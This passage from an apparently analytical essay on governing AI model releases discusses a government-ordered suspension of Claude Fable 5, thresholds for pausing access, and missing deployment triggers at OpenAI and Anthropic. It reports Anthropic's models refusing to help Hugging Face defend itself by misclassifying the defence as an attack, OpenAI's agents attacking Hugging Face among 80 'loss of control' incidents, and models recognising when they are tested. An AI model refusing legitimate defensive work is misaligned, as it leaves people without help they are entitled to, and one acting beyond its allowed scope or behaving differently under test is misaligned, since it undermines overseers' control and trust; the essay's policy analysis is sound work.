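A government can also reverse a release. In June 2026, three days after the launch of Claude Fable 5, the United States issued an order against foreign access to the model, which led Anthropic to suspend it for every customer for roughly 18 days.

The order applied to users based on who they were, not how they used the model, so a foreign hospital checking its own code lost access just as a foreign spy did. Some observers doubted that the government had understood the danger. Later that month, Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-5.6* of the White House's "misunderstandings around Fable and what is and isn't worrisome".

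Customers in the United States lost the model because of an order that wasn't about them. In the running example, suspending a benign model completely for 18 days causes a loss of about 0.5 units, compared with about 0.4 for limiting it to vetted users for the same time. These figures are small because they average the loss over everyone. A company that had built its work around Fable in those first three days, or a security team in the middle of repairs, would have lost far more.

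A complete suspension also needs somewhat stronger evidence than a partial one. With the example's illustrative payoffs, restricting access to vetted users is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 7.3%. Cutting off everyone also gives up the 2 units from vetted users, which raises the threshold to 9.1%. Anthropic's experience suggests that developers should build the means to withdraw a model from one group of users before they need it. Otherwise, complying with an order that covers only one group means cutting off other users too.

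Users who lose access to a model may also switch to an open one that nobody can take away. When Hugging Face was fighting off OpenAI's agents in July, Anthropic's models refused to help because they misclassified the defence as an attack, and Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model, Forlini reports. A suspension would have left Hugging Face with the same problem as the refusal did. If withdrawals become common, cautious organisations will probably keep an open model in reserve, and withdrawing a model will then prevent less harm.

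A suspension also needs a condition for ending it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a similar point about the company's pause in August, arguing that a pause should give a lab enough time to meet a safety bar rather than last for a fixed period, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Without such a condition, people outside the lab can't tell whether access has returned because the danger has passed or because pressure to restore it has grown.

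### The missing triggers

OpenAI does several parts of adaptive management fairly well. It states its aims, publishes the capability thresholds at which it requires stronger safeguards, and pays for extensive monitoring. It also admits uncertainty by announcing what it "cannot rule out" about its next product. Walters found decision makers reluctant to admit uncertainty.

OpenAI has withdrawn and then restored access to a model at least once. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published by OpenAI on 20 July, describes a model built for long tasks that a limited number of employees had been using. The model failed in ways that the company's tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The company could correct the failures easily because few people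 had access when they occurred.

The main gap is in planning before the action. OpenAI's August and September posts on Astra don't forecast how many incidents to expect if the safeguards work and how many if they don't. Without such a forecast, a count of incidents is hard to interpret. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Eighty may be alarming, or it may be what one would expect from a company that has greatly expanded its monitoring and now notices incidents it used to miss.

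OpenAI also hasn't published the results that would make it hold or reverse a release. The capability thresholds determine when a model needs stronger safeguards, but only people inside the company know what standard GPT-6.1 failed to meet. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows it to reassess risks after deployment using incidents and monitoring, which is useful but doesn't commit it to act. Similarly, Anthropic hasn't announced any condition for ending its November pause in general releases.

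OpenAI has moved some way towards firm triggers for training. Its guidelines of 29 September recommend thresholds that block a run if a model too often recognises that it is being tested, and alerts that automatically pause a run before it does harm. But the guidelines don't cover deployment, and OpenAI calls the safety cases behind them an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

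Developers have reasons to keep some triggers private. An attacker who knows that a programme will close after three incidents knows they can cause two without closing it. A company that publishes its numbers may also be tempted to define incidents narrowly so that it never reaches them. A developer could address both problems by giving its triggers to outside assessors before the release and publishing them afterwards, so that nobody can change them unnoticed. METR, which is already examining OpenAI's monitoring, could hold such a list.

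In the running example, the list would be short. If the monitoring catches every incident, the developer widens access after 20 days with no incidents, 58 days with one, or 97 days with two, and holds until then. If the monitoring catches only a quarter of incidents, the developer widens access after 78 days with none, and each incident adds about five months to the wait. These numbers are illustrative, and a real developer would debate every one of them. Before using the list, it would also have to stage its own attacks to measure what share of incidents its monitoring catches.
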